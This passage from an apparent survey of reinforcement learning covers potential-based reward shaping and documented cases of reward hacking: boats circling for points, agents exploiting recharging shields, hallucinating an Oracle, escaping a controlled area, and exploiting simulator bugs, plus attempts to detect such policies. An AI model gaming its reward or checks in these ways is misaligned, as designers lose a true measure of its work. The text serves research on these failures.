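The obvious repair is to take the bonus back when the agent loses ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how much to take back. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ(s), which is a number for each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives the usual reward plus

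F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses over an episode, with the usual discounting. For an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves, both times multiplied by the same power of γ. These pairs cancel (the sum *telescopes*), leaving only the first and last potentials. The agent can't influence the first, because it doesn't choose where it starts. If the last is zero, every episode from a given start receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), so the bonus can't make one policy better than another. If the episode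 never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards zero and the result is the same, as long as the potential is bounded.

In the corridor, with minus the distance as the potential, three very different routes earn the same total.

| Distance from the goal | Bonus at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2 → 1 → 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 1 → 0 | 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → … forever | 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, −0.7, … | 3.0 |

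The agent does earn 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57 from the first loop, but it is then back where it started, two steps later, and the 3.0 it can still earn is now worth only 0.81 × 3.0 = 2.43. The loop only gives the agent part of what it would have earned anyway, sooner. It also delays the goal, so the +1 for reaching it is worth 0.66 instead of 0.81. Single steps around a loop can therefore bring a positive bonus, as Bahrpeyma points out, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

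Many progress rewards leave out the γ, including the one for the racing drone Swift, which is the reduction in distance to the next gate. This is equivalent to using the exact bonus and subtracting a penalty of (1 − γ) times the remaining distance at every step. The theorem doesn't cover this penalty, though in a race it encourages the right behavior.

Another way to see the result is through values. Klassen's slides show that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount:

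Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The best action in each state is therefore still the best, and a nearly optimal policy remains so. The formula also suggests a good choice for the potential Φ(s), which is the value of s under the best policy. With that choice, the shaped value of every state would be zero, and the agent could recognise a good action from the next reward alone. Ng and his colleagues approximated this value in a grid world where each step cost 1 and a move went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, or roughly minus the number of steps the agent would need.

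Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus of any other form may change which policy is best. Not every such bonus does harm, however. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone from a bonus at every step. An agent can't collect the one-time bonus repeatedly, but that bonus can still change the route the agent prefers. A bonus at every step can make longer episodes more attractive.

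### The potential at the end of an episode

The cancellation leaves one term that the agent can influence, γᴺΦ(s_N), because its actions determine where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The potential of the preceding state is the same for both, so it can be left out of the comparison. With shaping, the final step is then worth 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

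His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The final step then removes whatever potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the final *bonus* to zero instead. This doesn't work because the states just before the two endings can have different potentials, and nothing would cancel them.

The rule that the final state must have a potential of zero is easy to break. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), which proposes using a language model's scores as potentials, checks the theorem on a problem with three states. The best policy was the same with all four potentials tested, one of them up to 20 times as large as the rewards. But with a potential of 1 everywhere, the paper reports a shaped value of 0.71 for a start whose unshaped value is 0.9. This equals 0.9 + 0.81 − 1, so the final state's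 potential must have been left at 1. Setting it to zero would have given −0.1. The error did not change the best policy in these tests, but a final potential of −2 would have made it better never to finish.

Grześ applies the rule to time limits too, so a state has a potential of zero in an episode that the limit ends there and its usual potential in all others. This is right for a learner that counts no rewards after the limit. If the learner instead treats the limit as an interruption and includes the value of the final state, as Knox advises, that state should keep its usual potential, because its value already accounts for that potential.

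### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what the bonus does to a Q-learning table. With shaping, the bracket in the update is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Moving the potentials next to the Q-values gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the ordinary update for a table in which every Q-value is higher by Φ(s). A learner that receives the bonus therefore makes the same updates as a learner without the bonus whose Q-values start at Φ(s) instead of 0. The two also choose the same actions if their choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, as in ε-greedy exploration.

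In the corridor, this amounts to starting the values at −3, −2 and −1 for the cells three, two and one steps from the goal. Two cells from the goal, the target for a step forwards is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, which is above the starting value of −2, so the first update raises that step's value. The target for a step back is 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7, so the first update lowers that step's value, and the agent begins to prefer stepping forwards before it has reached the goal.

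It also follows that a bad potential gives the agent a bad first guess that learning has to correct. Wiewiora warns that when starting values are below the true ones, the time an agent needs just to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. When they are above the true ones, that time grows much more slowly in environments without randomness, because the estimated value of each action falls after the agent tries it, and the agent moves on to the others.

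Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the learner's starting values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The bonus was then 0 for the best actions and negative for all others. A Q-learning agent whose values started at 0 soon found the goal efficiently, but agents whose values started at 1 or −1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. When the values start at 1, even the best action turns out worse than the agent's estimate at first, so the agent has to try every action several times. When they start at −1, a wrong action can turn out better than its estimate, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first.

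To fix this, Müller and Kudenko add a constant c to the potential of every state except the final ones. The best policy stays the same, but the reward for each ordinary step changes by −(1 − γ)c, which can make up for a mismatch with the starting values. In a second grid experiment, with a reward only at the goal, they tried several constants for each of three starting values, and only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

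The constant has a side effect at the end of the episode, when the agent gets it all back at once. When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching constant was large and negative, so the agent received a large bonus however the episode ended, even if it ran out of time. In some runs the agent then learned very quickly, but in others it got stuck returning to a place where time had once run out. The choice of constant also mattered for DQN, which uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a DQN agent solved the task reliably with only two of the constants Müller and Kudenko tried.

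### Lava in the way

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) ran the most direct test with obstacles in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They trained PPO agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In the LavaCrossing task, a line of lava with a single opening runs across the grid, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. In SimpleCrossing, the line is a harmless wall. The map changes in every episode. An agent that reaches the goal gets a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly it arrives, and each episode ends after at most 324 steps.

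The agents had no memory and saw only a window of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells that moved with them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept everything else the same and varied the shaping:

- no shaping
- a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal
- the same potential, lowered a little in the cells next to lava
- a potential based on the shortest path around the lava or wall
- a one-sided bonus, which paid for reductions in the straight-line distance and charged nothing for increases.

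They scaled both distances so that the potential was −1 at the start, and set it to zero at the goal and in lava. Including a follow-up experiment, there were 160 runs of three million steps each, ten for every condition. They had fixed the main comparisons in advance. Every 20,000 steps they tested the agent on 20 new maps, and they summarised each run by the area under its success curve, which is close to the average success rate over the whole of training. The results for LavaCrossing were:

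| Shaping | View | Area under the curve | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7×7 | 0.56 | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Straight line | 7×7 | 0.45 | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Straight line, lower near lava | 7×7 | 0.47 | 64% | 1 of 10 | 56.3% |
| Shortest path | 7×7 | 0.84 | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| One-sided bonus | 7×7 | 0.00 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
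| None | 5×5 | 0.44 | 71% | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
| Straight line | 5×5 | 0.45 | 71% | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| Shortest path | 5×5 | 0.79 | 89% | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |

("Early" means the first 500,000 steps.)

The shortest-path potential improved on no shaping with both views, but the improvement was barely statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499, after correction for multiple comparisons) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on the success curve.

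The failures of the unshaped agents explain why. After about 100,000 steps they seldom died and mostly ran out of time, and in 88% of those cases they hadn't crossed the line of lava because they couldn't find the opening. The shortest path to the goal leads through the opening, but a straight line usually meets the lava somewhere else. Among agents with the larger view, those given the straight-line potential ran out of time before crossing the lava in 23% of final test episodes, compared with 6% for those given the shortest-path potential.

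The agent failed to learn its task in all 20 runs with the one-sided bonus, ten with lava and ten with a wall. When tested without random actions, these agents moved in loops in almost every episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells is worth up to about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, while the goal is worth less than 1. These agents also had the fewest early deaths in lava, presumably because they spent their time circling.

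### Why shaping led agents into lava

With the larger view, the straight-line potential raised the share of early episodes that ended in lava from 22.5% to 53.3%. This happened because the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, the potential is about −0.5. Stepping into lava from there raises it to zero, which earns an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

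Over the whole episode, an agent that dies and one that arrives receive the same discounted bonus of 1, but only the one that arrives also gets the task's reward. Dying is therefore never the best policy. But PPO relies on its own predictions of future reward. If those predictions were accurate, the value of the cell beside the lava would already include the 0.5, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the prediction error δ would then be the same as without shaping. If an untrained network predicts a value near 0, however, the error is about +0.5, and the update makes the step into lava more likely.

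The shortest-path potential has the same flaw, but it caused fewer deaths, probably because it draws agents towards the opening rather than the lava. Lowering the potential next to lava didn't help. It discourages the agent from approaching, but it also increases the bonus for the final step into the lava and penalises the opening, which is next to lava.

A designer could avoid the bonus for dying by adding 1 to the potential, so that it runs from 0 at the start to nearly 1 beside the goal. A step into lava would then usually bring a penalty, but so would the step into the goal, which would weaken the signal the agent is supposed to find. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this shift only in SimpleCrossing, for a different reason.

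### Loops without an explanation

In SimpleCrossing, shaping made little difference with the 7×7 view. The unshaped agents already had an area under the curve of 0.89, and the two potentials gave 0.90 and 0.88. With the 5×5 view, shaping lowered the area from 0.94 to 0.82 with the straight-line potential and to an average of 0.65 with the shortest-path potential. The shortest-path average was so low because three of the ten runs never learned. In nearly every training episode, those three agents went round in loops until time ran out.

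The failures at first seemed to come from a bonus for standing still. With γ = 0.99 and a negative potential, an agent that stays in place receives a bonus at every step equal to 1% of its scaled distance from the goal. Discounting cancels these bonuses in the full return, but their undiscounted sum grows with the length of the episode. In the three failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.5 to 2.8 in total, while those that reached the goal collected about 2.1.

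Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential, which turns the bonus for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the average fell slightly, to 0.61, so the bonus for standing still can't be the whole explanation. They mention two other possible causes but tested neither. The network has to predict a value that depends on the distance to the goal, which an agent with a small window often can't see. Their software also continually rescales the rewards, which changes the size of the bonus during training.

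The study is also limited to two small grids and one standard set of PPO settings, which may suit some rewards better than others, as Booth and colleagues found in their eating game. The comparisons of early deaths and the experiment with the shifted potential were not planned in advance. The shortest-path potential requires a full map during training, so its advantage may come partly from that extra information rather than from the shaping itself. The size of the window made no detectable difference to how much shaping helped, by the measure chosen beforehand, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

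### Best policy and course of learning

The theorem compares policies by their full return and doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so it is compatible with everything that went wrong with the two potentials in MiniGrid. Hounwanou and colleagues also warn that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, even though the best policy stays the same.

Other recent results also suggest that the choice of potential matters more than the guarantee. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), who used the agent's own value estimates as the potential and found that this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, whose drones flew at 9 metres per second and reached the goal in 44% of flights when rewarded for progress along the shortest route, but in none when rewarded for progress in a straight line. The shortest-route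 reward was not in the exact potential form, so the advantage of measuring distance around obstacles doesn't seem to depend on that form.

The potential can change during training, as it does in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), where a vision-language model keeps revising it. Bahrpeyma's condition for this is that the reward must add a state's current potential when the agent arrives and subtract that same number when the agent leaves. A learner that stores old experience can break this rule by recalculating only one of the two numbers. The result covers only which policies are best, so a changing potential may make the agent learn faster or slower.

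Sometimes the designer wants the added reward to change the best policy. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it couldn't observe, though their usual positions were the same in every episode. The arm avoids the collision penalty whether it passes a pillar at 1 millimetre or at 50, and every step lowers its reward, so the best path nearly touches the pillar. The trained arm kept a minimum distance of 9.6 millimetres. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 millimetres to 55, the arm reached the goal without a collision in fewer than 10% of attempts.

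Hao then added a penalty that starts 80 millimetres from a pillar and grows as the arm gets closer:

penalty ∝ ((80 − distance) / 80)²

The arm now kept 47.9 millimetres away, and it succeeded in more than 88% of attempts at every thickness, although its path was about 19% longer. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times as large produced a safety margin in only one or two runs out of ten. The new penalty works because it applies at every step the arm spends near a pillar and is never offset later. If Hao had used the same quantity as a potential, the bonuses and penalties would have cancelled by the end of the episode, and the best path would again have nearly touched the pillar.

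## What do agents do when the score differs from the designer's aim?

The agent on the simulated bicycle earned plenty of reward by riding in circles but never reached its goal. This is *reward hacking*, also commonly called specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the arm turned the brick upside down.

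Dharna and colleagues sort cases where the score differs from the designer's aim into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent plays within the rules but collects reward for the wrong thing. In the second, the reward expresses the aim reasonably well, but the environment has a bug or a missing rule that lets the agent collect reward without doing the task. Designers usually fix the first kind by changing the reward and the second by fixing the bug or adding the rule. The kinds overlap because either change can often fix the same case.

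### Circling the lagoon

The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players are meant to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the boat was racing.

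The trained agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in circles, timing each lap to hit the targets just as they came back. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players' average.

The targets have the same fault as the bicycle's one-sided bonus, because the boat loses nothing by returning to where it was.

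Whether circling is better than racing also depends on how long the episode lasts. Here is an example with invented numbers and no discounting. A boat takes 100 seconds to finish the course, which ends the episode, and on the way it hits 48 targets worth 10 points each. It could instead spend 40 seconds getting to the lagoon, hitting nothing on the way, and then hit three targets every 5 seconds. Racing earns 480 points once, and circling earns 30 points per lap. In an episode of T seconds, circling therefore earns more if

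30 × (T − 40) / 5 > 480

which is true when T is more than 120. With a time limit of 150 seconds, the agent should circle, but any one of three changes would make racing the better choice:

| Change | Points for racing | Points for circling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 660 |
| Time limit of 110 seconds instead of 150 | 480 | 420 |
| Targets reappear after 10 seconds instead of 5 | 480 | 330 |
| Bonus of 500 for finishing | 980 | 660 |

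These repairs can also stop working when another setting of the task changes. If the designer adds the bonus and later raises the time limit to 300 seconds, the boat has time to circle for two minutes, return to the start and still finish. It then earns 720 + 480 + 500 = 1,700 points, compared with 980 for racing straight away. Counting each target only once is a more robust repair, because the lagoon is then worth 30 points however long the episode lasts.

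Dharna and colleagues likewise think that the real agent would probably not have circled if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon, so a designer can't judge a reward without looking at the whole environment. Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, such as learning from human demonstrations or feedback, but did not report trying any of them on CoastRunners.

### Shields that recharge

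The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the team fights an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) also counts damaging and killing enemies. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the weights as 10 for a kill and 200 for a win.

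Some enemies have shields that absorb damage and slowly recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the design of the challenge, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to spare these enemies, wait for their shields to recover and then damage them again. Against five enemies, at 10 points per kill and 200 for the win, finishing the battle earns 5 × 10 + 200 = 250 points. If each point of damage also earns 1, a team can score more by never finishing, as long as it does more than 250 points of extra damage to recharging shields.

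Dharna and colleagues write that the designers patched this exploit, but it came back. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a battle between three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range. After a little training, the agents controlling the Stalkers won almost every time. Then their return rose quickly while their win rate fell. The median win rate across ten training runs was 0%, although two other learning methods reached 100% in the same battle. A designer who tested the reward only with those two methods would have had little reason to suspect it.

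### Goodhart's law in NetHack

To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. Winning is far too rare to serve as the only reward, so researchers usually reward changes in the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turned the game into a training environment, says that rewarding the score might not be enough to teach an agent to win.

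A competition the following year supported their doubts. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, ranked entries by the number of ascensions and then by median score. No entry came close to ascending, so median score decided the ranking. Several entries stayed mostly on the first level, where weak characters were safer from monsters. But they also found less food there, which probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation. The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, while human players who ascend average 6.98 million.

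This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among people trying to ascend, a high score generally goes with good play, but this correlation may not hold when the score itself is the aim. It has exceptions even among people, since some experts try to ascend with as low a score as possible.

Dharna and colleagues say that the agents learned to stay on the early levels, but this was at least partly a human decision, since Hambro and colleagues say some teams restricted their agents intentionally. The overall winner didn't learn. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes it as a hand-written program that stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, then went down quickly. Agents trained on the score don't always stay near the surface either. In the 2020 experiments, those playing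 as monks reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. The competition is therefore better evidence of what happens when people compete on a score than of how reinforcement learning responds to one.

Hambro and colleagues suggested that future competitions should count achievements on the way to ascension. Researchers have since added a measure of this kind without replacing the reward. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the change in score as the reward and reports progress through the game separately. This makes it easier to notice an agent that scores well without progressing, but gives the agent no new reason to progress. (Another NetHack agent earned its reward by hallucinating, as the next section explains.)

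### A reward for new sights

In Pokémon Red, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it wins its first badge, so Peter Whidden gave an agent extra reward for exploring, as Dharna and colleagues recount. The software stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen had no close match among them.

Whidden's agent earned reward for seeing screens that differed enough from earlier ones. It soon left the first room, but then it stayed in one part of the starting town, which had animated water and flowers and people walking about. If three such elements can each look ten different ways, they can combine into 1,000 different screens, so the agent could collect reward by standing still, which was easier than walking to the next town. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, and the agent began to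 explore the rest of the map.

As in CoastRunners, the problem came from the combination of the reward and the game. The same reward would have worked in a game without animations. It would also have caused less trouble if the software had compared lists of the objects on screen, because a flower's moving petals would not change the list.

### Fireballs that never formed

An environment can be at fault even when the reward is about as simple as it can be. For *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a room from the shooting game Doom. Its reward was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. The agent never played the real game during training. It practised in a neural network that had learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict what the game would show next and whether the player would die. (The agent learned through an evolutionary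 algorithm rather than reinforcement learning, but this also favours whatever raises the total reward.)

In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made a fireball disappear if one started to form, though neither works in Doom itself. The network simulating the game made wrong predictions in situations unlike those in its training data, and the agent had learned to bring those situations about. The agent also received the network's internal memory as an input, which probably made the errors easier to find.

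To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the network's predictions more random, using a setting called the temperature. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game, where they counted an average of more than 750 steps as success.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
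| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent got a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge, and in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which lasted 210 steps. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the network's errors harder to exploit. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 did best in the real game. At 1.30, the learned model was so difficult that the agent learned less from it.

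### Surfing boxes and phantom tables

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation phase, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The researchers wanted the teams to invent strategies that people might use.

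In an early version, the playing area had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, staying hidden behind it. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers then put walls around the area and added a penalty for going too far outside it. These fixes changed both the environment and the reward, so the case fits both kinds of reward hacking.

The teams then developed much as the designers had hoped. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps in place far from their shelter. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because agents could move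 themselves even when off the ground, and any box they held moved with them. Some hiders also got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at a corner.

The hiders eventually countered box riding by locking every box before they built their shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues left preventing such exploits to future research.

In Minecraft, a glitch gave an agent reward for items it had not made. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) first trained a network to imitate people in online videos of the game, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent earned reward for each item a person would collect along the way, such as 1 each for a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, and 4 for an iron pickaxe. Dharna and colleagues explain that if a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory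 quickly enough, the item appears without using up any materials. The reward code counted this item even though it can't be used for anything.

The agent learned to get its crafting table this way. It then couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, because that requires a real table.

Unlike circling in CoastRunners, this policy scored poorly even on the reward the agent was trained on. The logs, planks, sticks and table were worth 4 in total, while all the items before the first diamond were worth 24. But the agent had to use a real table many times to learn that a real one was worth more. The researchers avoided the problem by starting with a network that had extra training on the opening minutes of human games. This network was more likely to make a real table. They think it avoided the glitch because it could already carry out the basic steps, and that an agent which regularly reaches the later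 rewards gains little from returning to phantom tables.

### Are these only design errors?

Krakovna and colleagues attribute reward hacking to how people specified the task, and say the learning algorithm did what it was supposed to do. They point out that, for someone comparing algorithms, finding a loophole can even be a good sign. Many of the design errors look obvious afterwards, such as rewarding the agent repeatedly for the same target.

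These loopholes evidently weren't obvious beforehand, even to experienced researchers. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by April 2020. Dharna and colleagues present 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, not all of them reward hacking, from the work of more than 100 researchers. They write that most experienced developers have come to expect loopholes in most rewards. We can't tell from these collections how common loopholes are, because nobody counted the rewards that worked. The survey by Booth and colleagues gives a better indication, since seven of its 24 practitioners had found a loophole, but it was small and some of the others may have missed one.

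Better design would help, but designers can't check an assumption they don't know they are making. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had wrongly assumed that the simulator's physics made this impossible. They argue that the same can happen outside simulators. For instance, the designer of a traffic management system might assume that the routing software has no security holes.

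Some exploits were very easy to fix once researchers understood them; Whidden only had to change one number. The StarCraft shields and the hide-and-seek simulator were harder to fix, because the same exploit, or a new one, could still appear after researchers closed a loophole. In NetHack, researchers still haven't found a reward that is both frequent enough to learn from and closely tied to winning.

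An exploit can be harder to notice than to fix, because the return rises whether the agent exploits the reward or does what the designer intended. It often helps to track the true objective separately, as Knox advises. For example, the win rate exposed the trick with the shields, and a test in the real game exposed the agent that had learned in a faulty copy of Doom.

A separate measure, such as the win rate, can also fail to expose a problem. In some early StarCraft experiments, the researchers left out the rewards for damage and kills. Jakob Foerster, who took part in the work, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards went up and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. The agents had actually learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in AI then took over their units and fought quite well. The win rate would not have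 revealed this, because the agents' side was winning. The researchers discovered it only when they watched the agents play. They stopped it by changing what happened at the boundary, though a penalty for crossing it might also have worked. Watching can also fail, as it did with a robot claw, described in a later section, that only seemed to grasp an object.

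## Do more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more?

The cases in the previous section became known because something went wrong, so they can't show whether a better agent would have exploited the same rewards more or less. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents of varying capability on them, and scored each agent on a separate reward that represented the true objective.

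### Nine flawed rewards

The agent has one of four tasks: controlling a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Some of the proxy rewards gave the wrong weight to something that mattered, while others replaced it with a different measure or measured it in only one place. Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

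| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
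| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting, instead of the game score | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes, but not suddenly |

The clearest case is a car that has to join a highway from a slip road. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road.

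An example with invented numbers shows why this earns more reward. Ten cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway, and an eleventh is waiting to join. If it merges, all eleven drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other ten drive at 25, and the eleventh stands still for the remaining five minutes of the episode.

| | Average speed | Average time on the road |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 20.0 m/s | 50 s |
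| The car stops | 22.7 m/s | 64 s |

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of behaviour a *phase transition*. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen a car merge properly, with no sign in the trend that this would change.

In Riverraid, greater skill improved both the proxy reward and the game score. The proxy rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting, although shooting enemies is a main source of points. Larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. However, a few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which let them survive without shooting.

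Network size is only one kind of capability. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true return first rose and then fell, even though larger networks had done no harm with that reward. Giving the cars finer control over their acceleration also lowered the true return, and more testing for infection in the epidemic lowered it slightly. The proxy return hardly changed in those two experiments, so the agents had settled on policies with a lower true return without exploiting the proxy any more successfully.

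The count of five harmful proxies in nine should be read carefully, because three of the five come from the traffic simulator and the other two depend heavily on what the researchers chose as the true objective. In the diabetes task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar and counted as worse only because they used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment loses money if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units, though many patients would still choose it.

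Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the problematic policies automatically, by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had checked. They measured how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one; guessing would give 50%. All three detectors they list fell below 60% on at least one of five tasks. For the car on the slip road, two scored 53% and 55%, and the third scored 71%.

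### A hallucinated Oracle

A stronger agent can also reach parts of a game that weaker agents never see. One task in NetHack gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) added a second reward for events that a language model rated as promising, such as a door opening. With both rewards, the agent completed the task in about 30% of attempts, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues.

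However, the agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster with a hallucinogenic corpse. It killed and ate the mold, which made other monsters appear on the screen as random characters. Then it stood near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle, if it survived that long. The success check used only what was displayed, so it counted this as finding the Oracle.

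The flaw was always in the task, but earlier agents couldn't survive long enough or explore widely enough to find it. Their failure to exploit it was therefore not evidence that the reward was sound. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' explanation that the added reward made the agent's search more powerful.

But the solution the agent found depended on more than power. When Klissarov and colleagues slightly reworded the instructions to the language model, which changed the second reward, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. They also tried a version of the task that didn't count success during hallucinations, and their method still worked, though less often. They call the original failure "misalignment by composition" because each reward on its own had led to reasonable behaviour.

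### When can a proxy be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe however hard an agent optimises them. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

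For example, a delivery car could follow one of three policies. It arrives on time under policy A, late under B, and never under C. The proxy rewards only on-time deliveries.

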